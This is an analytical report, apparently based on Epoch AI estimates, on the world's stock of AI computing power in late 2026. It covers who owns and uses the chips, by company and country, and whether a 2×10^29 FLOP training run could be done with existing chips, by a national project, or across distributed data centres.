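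There is more reason to doubt Anthropic's figure, because its main input, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors about a competitor. That input would put Anthropic at about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, and Epoch AI uses a wider range to allow for error. Computing power at DeepMind and Meta's laboratory is hard to estimate because outsiders can't see how the parent companies divide their chips between advanced AI and products such as advertising.

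All these estimates will be well out of date by now. OpenAI's capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and in May Epoch AI thought it likely that OpenAI and Anthropic would both see another year of about fourfold growth. That would give OpenAI about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, if the data centres opened on time. Anthropic's spending also suggests rapid growth. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

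Together the five laboratories were using about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI concluded in May that their combined share was probably less than half of the world's operational capacity, and the September figures mostly support that. Their share was 38% if 16 million H100e were running worldwide. If the typical installation delay was as long as two quarters, only 12 million were running and the share was 51%, which would contradict Epoch AI's conclusion.

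Much of the other half is used for work that few people would call frontier AI. Meta and Google run large recommendation models that choose posts, videos and advertisements. Third-party estimates suggest that Meta's used about half of its chips in mid-2025. Smaller developers train their own models, and many companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI also mentions image generation, biology and robotics as uses.

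AI laboratories are taking a growing share of the world's computing capacity for AI. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% and kept growing a third faster than the world's stock, they would hold about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as a naive illustration. To reach that share, both companies would have to displace customers who already hold long contracts.

### Who owns the chips

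Most AI developers rent their computing power, so the companies that use it are often not the ones that own it. The five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google owned the most, with about 5 million Nvidia H100 equivalents (H100e), or a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that nearly 4 million of that was in Google's own TPUs. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together owned a little over a third of the world total.

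Chinese companies owned just over 5%, and SpaceXAI about 3%. The remaining fifth belonged to smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and to owners that Epoch AI does not name.

These shares are less certain than the sales totals they come from. Epoch AI estimates them by dividing each designer's sales among the likely buyers, using analysts' estimates, company accounts, capital spending and its own data on large sites. A mistake about how Nvidia's output was split between, say, Microsoft and Oracle would change both companies' shares but not the five-company total. The 71% total is therefore more reliable than any single company's share, except perhaps Google's.

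### Which countries have them

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI estimated these shares in October 2026, mainly from customs records. If they still hold, about 36 million of the 50 million H100e sold by December 2026 are in the United States and about 5 million are in China. The American share is close to the hyperscalers' 71% by coincidence, since the hyperscalers' figure measures ownership rather than location.

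China's 10% is nearly twice the share that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. They then had about 1.16 million H100e, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to the New York Times as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The two shares cover different periods, and the ownership count excludes chips smuggled in violation of US export controls. Researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that smugglers brought more than 100,000 A100s and H100s into China in 2024. Smuggling on that scale adds noticeably to China's stock but is far too small to close the gap with the United States.

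Chinese firms also rent computing power abroad, so they can use more than they own. US export rules generally allow such rentals, subject to checks on the customer and the use. Epoch AI excludes them from both its ownership count and its smuggling estimates. Beijing could not physically seize the chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

American companies also own or rent chips abroad. Oracle has a site at Batam in Indonesia that held about 84,000 H100e in spring 2026, and Microsoft rents capacity at Sines in Portugal, where the British cloud company Nscale owns the chips. A count of chips in the United States excludes both sites, while a count of chips owned by American companies includes Batam but not Sines.

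### Moving capacity by contract

Companies already reassign blocks of capacity large enough for a frontier training run. The clearest case is Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents, somewhat more than the roughly 250,000 that OpenAI's description of the chips used to train GPT-6 Astra implies. Its capacity equals half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025 and a quarter of what Anthropic was using then.

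Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than twice its reported cloud bill for 2025. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1, the price would be about $5.70 an hour for each H100e, nearly three times the $1.95 that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic paid in 2024. The true price is lower by an unknown amount because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid a large premium.

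A laboratory short of computing power paid a rival that had some to spare, without a government order and without having to move the chips. SpaceX could give up the older site because Colossus 2 was growing quickly. SpaceX has since taken on Google as a customer too. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, shares part of the capacity so that it can develop models jointly with SpaceXAI.

A state that wanted a few hundred thousand H100e could plausibly pay for them in the same way. Several million would be much harder to get, because customers have already reserved much of the world's capacity under long contracts. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026 as OpenAI and Anthropic bought more. A government bidding for a tenth of the operational stock would push prices up further and have to persuade many customers to give up their contracts at about the same time.

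### How many owners a government would have to reach

A government would need to deal with one owner to claim the largest site, Colossus 2. SpaceX owns its chips, although Anthropic and Cursor also run work there.

Five companies hold 71% of the world's AI computing capacity, and a government would need to claim the capacity of at most four of them to get half of the world's total. The smallest of the five can hold no more than a fifth of their combined share, or about 14% of the world's capacity, which leaves at least 57% for the other four. Adding SpaceX brings the combined share to about 74%. On extrapolated figures for December 2026, these six companies, all American, own roughly 37 million H100 equivalents.

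Claiming the last quarter of AI computing capacity would involve many more parties than claiming the first three quarters, and would add much less. That last quarter includes China's chips, which no other government could take, and capacity held by smaller cloud companies in many countries.

A government claim on the chips would affect their users as well as their owners. Adding OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all the computing capacity they use, brings the total to only eight companies. But hyperscalers also rent capacity to a great many ordinary customers, and a large claim on their chips would affect those customers too.

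At some sites, the company that owns the chips and the company that uses them are under different governments. At Stargate UAE, G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, owns the chips and OpenAI is to use them. Epoch AI expects the site to grow from 250,000 H100e in December 2026 to 2 million by January 2028. The US government has authority over OpenAI, but the chips will be in the UAE and belong to an Emirati company. At Lake Mariner in New York State, the cloud company Fluidstack owns the chips, and G42 and Anthropic are the two users.

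## Whether the existing stock is enough

The AI chips running in early December 2026 could probably complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, but only if almost all of them, in every country, worked on it together. The chips in the United States alone would need a few days to a month longer. No single developer could finish the run within nine months, and no single site could come close to doing so.

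At 40% utilisation, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs about 29 million H100e for 100 days in 8-bit arithmetic, or 58 million in 16-bit. Over 270 days, it needs 11 million in 8-bit or 22 million in 16-bit.

The table gives the largest training run that each pool of chips could do, in units of 10²⁸ FLOP. In the same units, one very large site could do a run of 2 in 2028, the runs forecast for 2030 and 2031 are about 20, and the trillion-dollar cluster's run is 100.

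| Pool of chips | Million H100e | 100 days, 16-bit | 100 days, 8-bit | 270 days, 16-bit | 270 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, sold | 50 | 17 | 34 | 46 | 92 |
| World, running | 31–39 | 11–13 | 21–27 | 29–36 | 57–72 |
| United States, running | 22–28 | 8–10 | 15–19 | 21–26 | 41–52 |
| China, running | 3–4 | 1.1–1.3 | 2.1–2.7 | 2.9–3.6 | 5.7–7.2 |
| OpenAI, end of 2026, after fourfold growth | 7 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.5 | 13 |
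| Colossus 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.8 |

The figures in the two national rows are the world's running stock multiplied by the American and Chinese shares of chips sold (72% and 10%). This assumes that chips take equally long to install everywhere.

The 8-bit columns better reflect what a leading developer would do, because Epoch AI understands that the major laboratories now widely train in 8-bit. These columns may still overstate the training capacity of some pools, because the H100e includes a chip's 8-bit speed even when that speed applies only to whole numbers, and training normally needs fractional numbers.

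### The whole world's chips

The world has slightly more computing power running than it needs to do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. That would take 29 million H100e, and 31 to 39 million are running. A year earlier, at the end of 2025, 12 to 16 million were running, which could have done only about 10²⁹ FLOP in the same time.

The margin is thin, so the assumptions matter. The figure of 31 to 39 million assumes that sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales had stayed flat since the end of 2025, 28 to 32 million H100e would be running now, which is right at the threshold. At 30% utilisation, the bottom of the usual range for large runs, the requirement rises to 39 million, which even the most favourable estimate only just reaches. The same run would take 150 to 190 days in 16-bit arithmetic.

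None of these doubts changes the answer if training can take nine months. Even assuming 16-bit arithmetic and flat chip sales, the world's running chips could do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 270 days.

The chips now running could not complete a run of 10³⁰ FLOP in that time. They would need 375 to 470 days of 8-bit work. Adding every chip in storage would cut this to about 290 days, but those chips would first need buildings and electricity. However, 10³⁰ is a rounded figure. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar 2030 cluster could do 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, and today's running chips could do the same work in 260 to 330 days, about three times as long.

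The evolution anchor, however, requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, which would take all the chips sold so far about 80 billion years of continuous running. Even if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold every year, it would take 28 years to become large enough to finish the calculation in 270 days. The claim that existing chips are enough for any training run is therefore false, whatever utilisation or precision is assumed.

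### One country's chips

The United States narrowly fails the 100-day test, because its running chips would need about 105 to 130 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. In 270 days, they would reach that total in either 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, though only just in 16-bit.

Including idle chips, the United States has about 36 million H100e, enough to complete the run within 100 days. But a government would have to install several million chips before the run started, and CoreWeave's experience suggests that this takes weeks to months even when the building is ready.

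China's chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about twenty times the size of GPT-6 Astra's, in 100 days of 8-bit work. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take them more than two years. Chinese firms could also rent capacity abroad, but to finish the larger run within 270 days they would need to rent two or three times as much as China has at home.

The gap between the two countries therefore matters most for training runs between about 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which the United States could complete in nine months with its own chips but China could not. Below that range, both countries have enough chips, but it is less clear whether anyone could bring them together.

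### One developer's chips

OpenAI may have 7 million H100e by the end of 2026. In 100 days, these could do 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP at 8-bit precision, more than twice the size of the run that one very large site could do in 2028. Half of them, the share of its computing power that OpenAI used for research in 2025, could do 2.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's total capacity would therefore be enough for the largest run that companies are now constructing buildings for, although the capacity of any one of its buildings would not.

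A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take the same 7 million H100e about 14 months. OpenAI would have to stop serving customers for that whole time and would have no chips left for research.

Google comes closest to having enough computing power on its own. If it still owns a quarter of the world's AI computing power, it has 8 to 10 million H100 equivalents running and could do 1.4 to 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 270 days. To do so, it would have to turn away every cloud customer and switch off the models behind its own products.

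Epoch AI allowed for this in its 2024 forecast by assuming that one company could gather only 10% to 40% of the available supply for a single run. At the top of that range, a company would now have 12 to 16 million H100e, enough for 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 270 days but not in 100 days. No company appears to control that much. OpenAI used between 10% and 15% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025, including those serving its customers.

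### One site's chips

Colossus 2 reaches 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP only in a long 8-bit run. The site's capacity is also uncertain. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected 1.1 million H100e, not 1.5 million. At the lower figure, a 270-day 8-bit run would total almost exactly 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

A single site would need nearly twenty times the capacity of Colossus 2 to do 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, with about half of the growth coming from more chips and half from faster ones. If the largest site keeps to that pace, it will be able to do the computation in 270 days by early 2029 and in 100 days by early 2030. Planned growth is a little slower, since Meta's Hyperion is due to have about two and a half times Colossus 2's current capacity in January 2028.

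Adding more sites helps less than one might expect. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the institute's explorer covered 86 sites in September 2026, which together had an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. A pool with that share of the chips running today could do only about 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit work. The world passes the 100-day test because of the many chips outside the large, well-documented sites, and these are probably the hardest to bring into one run.

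### What a US national project could add

In November 2024 the top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence. Berg and Ho estimated in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) that such a project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.

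Berg and Ho assumed that the US government would start the project, that private companies' chips and other AI resources would go into it, and that its annual spending on computing would reach about the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at their peaks. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion. They also took political support for granted, because they were asking what was physically possible.

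They reached their estimate by two routes. The first starts from money. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s of 16-bit speed, and this improves by 30% a year. Moving to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed, utilisation is 40%, and the run lasts 100 days:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × (2.2 × 10¹⁰) × 2 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

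About 17 million H100e would do that much computation. Spending the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project would halve the result, to about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The second method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho estimated that the AI training hardware in the United States was worth about $99 billion in mid-2025, after depreciation. They projected Nvidia's revenue forward and applied the US share of the world's AI computing power to estimate that the country would add an average of $230 billion of hardware a year. The existing and added hardware would together come to about 27 million H100e, which they said could perform around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

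The last step gives too high a figure. At 40% utilisation, 27 million H100e perform 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic and 9 × 10²⁸ in 16-bit. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ in 8-bit would take either 65% utilisation, well above what large runs usually achieve, or about 160 days at 40%. The correction barely affects the headline, because 1.8 × 10²⁹ is closer to 2 × 10²⁹ than either published figure is. But the project would have no margin for a poor start or for chips that fail.

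Both routes depend on chips that nobody had bought when Berg and Ho wrote. The money route does not count existing chips. In the sales route, if the purchases run for three years, the chips already in place account for only about an eighth of the hardware's value. Their estimate was a forecast of purchases and did not mean a government could have seized enough computing power in 2025.

Companies have since made purchases on that scale themselves. Including idle chips, the United States already has about 36 million H100e, more than Berg and Ho expected a project to have at the end of 2027. This comparison slightly favors the current stock, because they counted only Nvidia's chips and the 36 million includes Google's and Amazon's. Still, the number of chips no longer looks like the main obstacle to a project of this size, though the owners would have to give them up or the government would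 have to take them.

The spending assumption also looks different now. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, equal to about 3% of US GDP and nearly four times Apollo's peak share of GDP. A government that spent $244 billion a year on chips would be competing with companies that together spend far more, and its orders would raise prices for everyone. Berg and Ho acknowledged that they had left out such price effects.

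They also estimated that putting American computing power under one organisation, without any extra spending, would give the largest project four to five times as much as it would otherwise have, or about a year of normal growth. The figures for December 2026 give a slightly smaller gain, because the chips running in the United States amount to three or four times what OpenAI would have. So a national project could do a much larger training run than any company, but the companies could reach the same size about a year later if they kept growing.

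Their electricity figure seems too low. They calculated that 27 million H100e would need 7.4 gigawatts, and they included the 40% utilisation in the calculation, apparently assuming that a chip doing 40% of its peak arithmetic draws 40% of its full power. Chips waiting for data still use a good deal of electricity. Without the utilisation factor, the same method gives about 18 gigawatts. A gigawatt of GB200s provides about 1.2 million H100e, which would put the requirement at around 22 gigawatts, although the newer chips due in 2027 would reduce it.

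Berg and Ho also noted that the government might launch such a project because of a war over Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from, and that the same war could cut off the supply of new chips. The project would then have to make do with the existing stock.

### How long a run can usefully last

Several of these tests fail for a 100-day run but pass if the run lasts 270 days. However, training methods and chips keep improving during a run, and the FLOP total doesn't account for this disadvantage of running longer.

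Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed date. A run that lasts L years has to begin L years before that date, with the methods and chips available then. If methods and chips together improve at a continuous rate r, the value of the run is proportional to

L × e^(−rL)

The first factor grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks as its methods and chips get older. The product is greatest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing power each year. So r is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4, and the best length is about 0.71 years. This matches Epoch AI's central estimate of 8.6 months, which has a 90% range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

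Frontier training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year. If that trend continued, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. The 270 days in the table are therefore about as long as a run should last under these assumptions.

A government that took over existing chips would already have its hardware, so only improvements in methods would be a reason to keep the run short, and the best length would rise to about 11 months. A run's value would still grow more slowly than its FLOP total. A 270-day run performs 2.7 times as many operations as a 100-day run on the same chips, but if both finish on the same day, it is worth only about 1.6 times as much because its methods are almost six months older.

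The rate of improvement in methods is the least certain input. Epoch AI's range is twofold to sixfold a year. At sixfold, with hardware improving at the same rate as before, the best length for a training run drops below six months. If AI systems speed up AI research, the best length could be shorter still, and the 100-day columns would be a better guide than the 270-day ones.

The formula also treats a run as fixed once it has begun. Epoch AI believes that developers can add newly bought chips partway through, with some engineering effort. If they could also adopt better methods during the run, a long run would lose less of its value.

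### Experiments and trial runs

The table assumes that every chip in a pool works on a single training run, but no developer operates this way. OpenAI's final training runs use roughly a tenth of its research computing, which is about half of its total computing.

Those proportions give a much smaller run when applied to a whole country. About 25 million H100e are running in the United States. If their users divided a year of that capacity as OpenAI does, about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP would go into final runs. A project with no customers could put everything into research, which would double the figure to 6 × 10²⁸. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take about a third of the country's chip time for the year. Even MiniMax, which had the highest share that Denain and Wu found, gave its final runs less than a quarter of its research spending.

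MiniMax's figure is also the least certain of the three. About 40% of the training computation behind it comes from a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to about 12%, close to the other two. That understates the share, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

The OpenAI share is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the company's spending figures come from documents it showed investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to estimate the final run for GPT-4.5, the largest in the group, from a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The share could easily be a few percentage points higher or lower, but it is very unlikely to be a third.

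A low share does not prove that a project must spend nine times as much on experiments as on its final run. Developers may run so many experiments because they have the chips and can't tell which ideas will work. A follower can skip some of these experiments by reading published papers, training on a leading model's output, or learning from a competitor's success that something is possible. Denain and Wu looked for evidence of this in the three companies. MiniMax fits the pattern but Z.ai does not, so the question remains open.

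A national project would be partly a follower, since it would start with everything its member companies had already learned. It could also stop them from repeating one another's experiments. But it would be attempting a run about 200 times larger than Astra, with nobody to copy. Experience from smaller runs would help, but the project would still have to find out what breaks at the new size.

There is enough computing power for trial runs. On a pool of 29 million H100e, a trial one-tenth the size of the final run would take ten days, and one a hundredth of its size would take one day. The delay comes from the work between trials, when engineers have to study the results, change something and try again. More chips do little to speed this up. Berg and Ho listed this delay among the reasons to doubt their date of 2027, and noted that GPT-4.5 had taken longer, and much more human effort, than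 expected.

The size of the final run can also be a poor guide to the total computing power a developer uses. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more computing power to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final run was smaller. OpenAI's spending on research computing nearly doubled in 2025, to a projected $9 billion. If a state commandeered chips for one enormous run and left its researchers none for experiments, it might get a worse model than a smaller run would have produced.

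### Whether there is enough to train on

A larger run also needs more data, and the amount depends on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. The best-known rule, called Chinchilla after the model DeepMind used to demonstrate it, is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would then train a model with about 41 trillion parameters on 820 trillion tokens.

Models that use only a small part of their parameters per token seem to do best with far more data. For a model that uses one-thirtieth of its parameters per token, a plausible ratio is 240 tokens for each parameter in use. At that ratio, the same run would need about 2,800 trillion tokens.

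In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and that this would grow 50% by 2030. Images and video could add the equivalent of another 400 trillion tokens, if a model can represent each image or second of video in 22 tokens. Audio would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion. After allowing for poor-quality material and repeated use of the same data, Epoch AI expected the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

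The low end of that range is too small for a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by a factor of three, while the high end is a thousand times larger than necessary. Epoch AI illustrated how one could get near the top:

- The web holds 2,000 trillion tokens of text.
- It also holds 40 trillion images and seconds of video, at 100 tokens each, which adds 4,000 trillion.
- This total doubles by 2030.
- Developers discard 80% of it as poor quality.
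- They train on what remains ten times over.

Each figure is a generous guess, and multiplying them gives 24,000 trillion tokens. Without the tenfold repetition, the total would be 2,400 trillion, which is enough under the Chinchilla rule but slightly too little for the sparse model above.

A developer with less data could still use all the FLOP, but the run would be worth less. Suppose it has 200 trillion tokens of good material and wants to train the sparse model, which needs fourteen times as much. It could train on the data nearly four times and make the model nearly four times larger, with 44 trillion parameters in use for each token. The run would still total 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The model would probably be worse than one trained on fresh data, and it would cost more to use.

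The main proposed solution to the data shortage is to have models write their own training data. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a developer can have a model write many computer programs, test each automatically, and keep those that work. Mathematics allows similar checks. Epoch AI suggested that models might also judge research papers or stories well enough to filter them, although it had less evidence for this.

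Generating such synthetic data takes computing power. Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a model with ten times as much computation as its current one. When the current model reasons step by step, its output improves about as much as it would with ten times the training, but each answer takes about ten times as much computation to produce. On these figures, generating the data for the new model takes about as much computation as training it. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would therefore require 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in total. The world's running chips could complete that in 270 days, but not in 100.

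Generating training data has sometimes taken even more computation than the training itself. For AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself to play Go, DeepMind used roughly 100 times as much computation to generate games as to train the model. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, and most subjects that a general model must learn have neither. When generated data can't be checked perfectly, extra computation eventually stops improving it. A model that trains too heavily on machine-written text may also stagnate or get worse, which researchers call model collapse. In 2024 Epoch AI expected synthetic data to help but considered the evidence mixed, and it left such data out of its estimates.

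Reinforcement learning is another way around the shortage, because the model learns from its own attempts at tasks. The developer needs tasks whose answers a computer can score, and can use the same tasks many times.

Reinforcement learning increases the number of chips a training run needs, because it keeps them much less busy than pre-training does. Suppose half of a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is pre-training at 40% utilisation and the other half is reinforcement learning at 10%. To finish in 100 days using 8-bit arithmetic, the first half would need 15 million H100e and the second 58 million, a total of about one and a half times all the chips ever sold. Over 270 days the requirement falls to 27 million H100e, which the world has and the United States may only just have. Most of that capacity would go into producing attempts at tasks. Since these attempts don't depend on one another, a developer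 could spread them over sites too far apart to share the pre-training.

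## Whether scattered chips can be joined in one run

The totals so far include chips in Tennessee, Iowa and Inner Mongolia as if they were parts of one machine. That is nearly accurate for generating the attempts that reinforcement learning needs, but pre-training is much harder to spread across sites because the chips need each other's results at every step. In distributed training, several data centres work on one run and exchange updates, and the longer the chips wait for those updates, the less efficient the training is.

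### How developers split a run

In data parallelism, developers first make several copies of the model and give each copy a different share of the batch. Each copy runs a forward and backward pass to produce a gradient, which lists how far and in which direction to move each parameter. The copies then average their gradients, make the same adjustment and start the next step. Every step therefore ends with an exchange of roughly one number per parameter.

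A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers also have to divide each copy. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* describes four ways to split a run, including data parallelism, and they need very different amounts of communication:

| Method | What each chip holds | What the chips exchange | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model, or part of one | Gradients | Once per step |
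| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | The output of those layers | At each boundary between chips |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the "experts", blocks of parameters that only certain tokens use | Tokens on their way to and from the experts | In every layer |
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each layer | Partial results of a single multiplication | After every one or two multiplications |

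Large runs combine these methods. The training run for Falcon-180B, a language model with 180 billion parameters, used 64 copies of the model. Its developers split each copy into 8 groups of layers and each group into 8 slices, for a total of 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 chips. Combining methods keeps traffic down because the traffic from each method grows with the number of copies, groups or slices it creates, while the number of chips grows with the product of all three.

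Links between chips have a bandwidth, the amount of data they carry each second, and a latency, the delay before a message arrives. A developer can add bandwidth by laying more fibre, but distance sets a minimum latency, because light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre. Tensor parallelism therefore stays inside a server or rack. *HybridEP* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that limited bandwidth also held back expert parallelism between data centres. That leaves data and pipeline parallelism for the long links.

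### How large a run can get before the chips wait

Even chips in the same building can sit idle waiting for data. When more chips share a run of fixed length, each gets a smaller piece of every multiplication. Multiplying two square tables of numbers with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes to memory. Halving d cuts the operations eightfold but the reads and writes only fourfold, so below some size the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

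In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined this effect with the traffic between chips. They estimated that a three-month run could use its hardware efficiently only up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The limit was lower for the H100 than for the older A100, because arithmetic speed had increased more than the speed of memory and links.

Past that point a developer can still buy size with wasted chips, until the run hits what the two researchers call the latency wall. Each step has to pass through all the layers twice, forward and backward, and with tensor parallelism the chips exchange results after each multiplication. With two multiplications per layer and 20 training tokens per parameter, a run can finish in time only if

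**4 × layers × latency ≤ run time × batch size ÷ (20 × parameters)**

The left side is the shortest possible step, and the right side is the time available for each step. With 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds, so at most about 1.8 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is enough to train a model with nearly 400 trillion parameters, using about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips does not raise this limit, but by the same formula, extending the run to nine months allows three times the parameters and so nine times the FLOP.

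The wall is a hundred times the forecast run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, but the efficiency limit is only a tenth of it. Whether the lower limit holds depends mostly on batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps with more work in each, but beyond a "critical" batch size the extra tokens teach the model little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch grows with the cube root of the model's size. A few days before they published, other researchers had measured faster growth, close to the square root of the number of training tokens. Using that rule, Epoch AI estimates that efficiency would fall at around 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

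Developers' practice supports the second figure. DeepSeek-v3, a Chinese model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, used batches of up to 63 million tokens, more than twice what even the faster rule gives for that amount of data. So a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is probably possible on a well-connected machine without heavy waste, but nobody has published batch-size measurements anywhere near that scale.

### A design for 23 sites

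Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) outlines how a 10-gigawatt training run could be spread across the eastern United States. Data centres would sit beside 23 gas power plants, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and 4,800 km of new fibre would connect them in a ring. The sites would hold about 3.7 million GB200 chips, or a little over 9 million H100e. At 30% utilisation, they would complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days.

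The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters, uses 4 trillion of them for each token and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. The rest of the calculation goes as follows:

- Extrapolating from published experiments gives a critical batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so the run takes about 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
- The exchange between sites should add at most 5% to each step, or about 250 milliseconds.
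- Light needs 24 milliseconds for the 4,800 km.
- The rest of the time has to be enough to send 72 trillion numbers between neighbouring sites, which takes a link of 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) a second in each direction.

That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but the network would add well under 1% to the cost of the buildings and chips. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. The buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks of chips more than $150 billion.

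The same fibre could carry a larger run. If the critical batch grows with the square root of the data, each step in training a dense model with 41 trillion parameters, which takes 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in total, would last about 7.4 seconds, and the exchange would take about 0.13 seconds. A sparse model trained with the same compute would have about 360 trillion parameters and need about five times the bandwidth to stay within the 5% limit.

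Epoch AI's estimate depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the problem of coordinating chips within each site is already solved. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found their limit there, and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is above it. The second is that the batch can be 1.1 billion tokens, 17 times DeepSeek-v3's largest. If the critical batch were a tenth as big, the sites would have to exchange gradients ten times as often, and each exchange would take almost half as long as the computing.

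The design also assumes newly built sites. Existing data centres do not have petabit links to one another. Microsoft said in 2025 that the network joining its AI data centres had a capacity of up to 400 terabits a second. Even if a single link had all that capacity, each exchange in the 23-site run would take about 3 seconds, making the run about 60% longer unless the chips could compute during the exchanges. Laying new fibre across several states requires money and permits, and Epoch AI expects the permitting to be complicated.

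### Tests over real distances

NVIDIA has tried ordinary data parallelism over a distance like those in the design. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 chips in Chicago, then did so again with half the chips in Chicago and half in Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed, and utilisation fell from 51% to 49%.

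The chips in each city first added up their gradients locally, so only the totals crossed the long link. They also sent the data in pieces while they kept computing. A round trip took 21 milliseconds, about twice the time light needs to travel through 2,000 km of fibre. If delays in the 23-site ring were also twice the theoretical minimum, each exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, just within the target.

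This was a real run, but GPT-6 Astra used more than thirty times as many chips. The small number of sites matters less, because the data that crosses each link in a ring is proportional to 2(n − 1)/n for n sites, which is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight and never more than 2. More sites do mean more links that can fail, and one slow site holds up all the others.

Companies already join sites that are close together. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Google was upgrading three sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles apart, with high-bandwidth fibre. WhiteFibre now sells smaller customers the use of two data centres 83 km apart as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026).

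### Exchanging updates less often

If petabit links don't exist, developers can change the training method so that sites exchange less data. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others, then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, apply the result to a shared model and resume training from it. With up to 500 steps between exchanges, the researchers cut traffic 500-fold and lost little performance.

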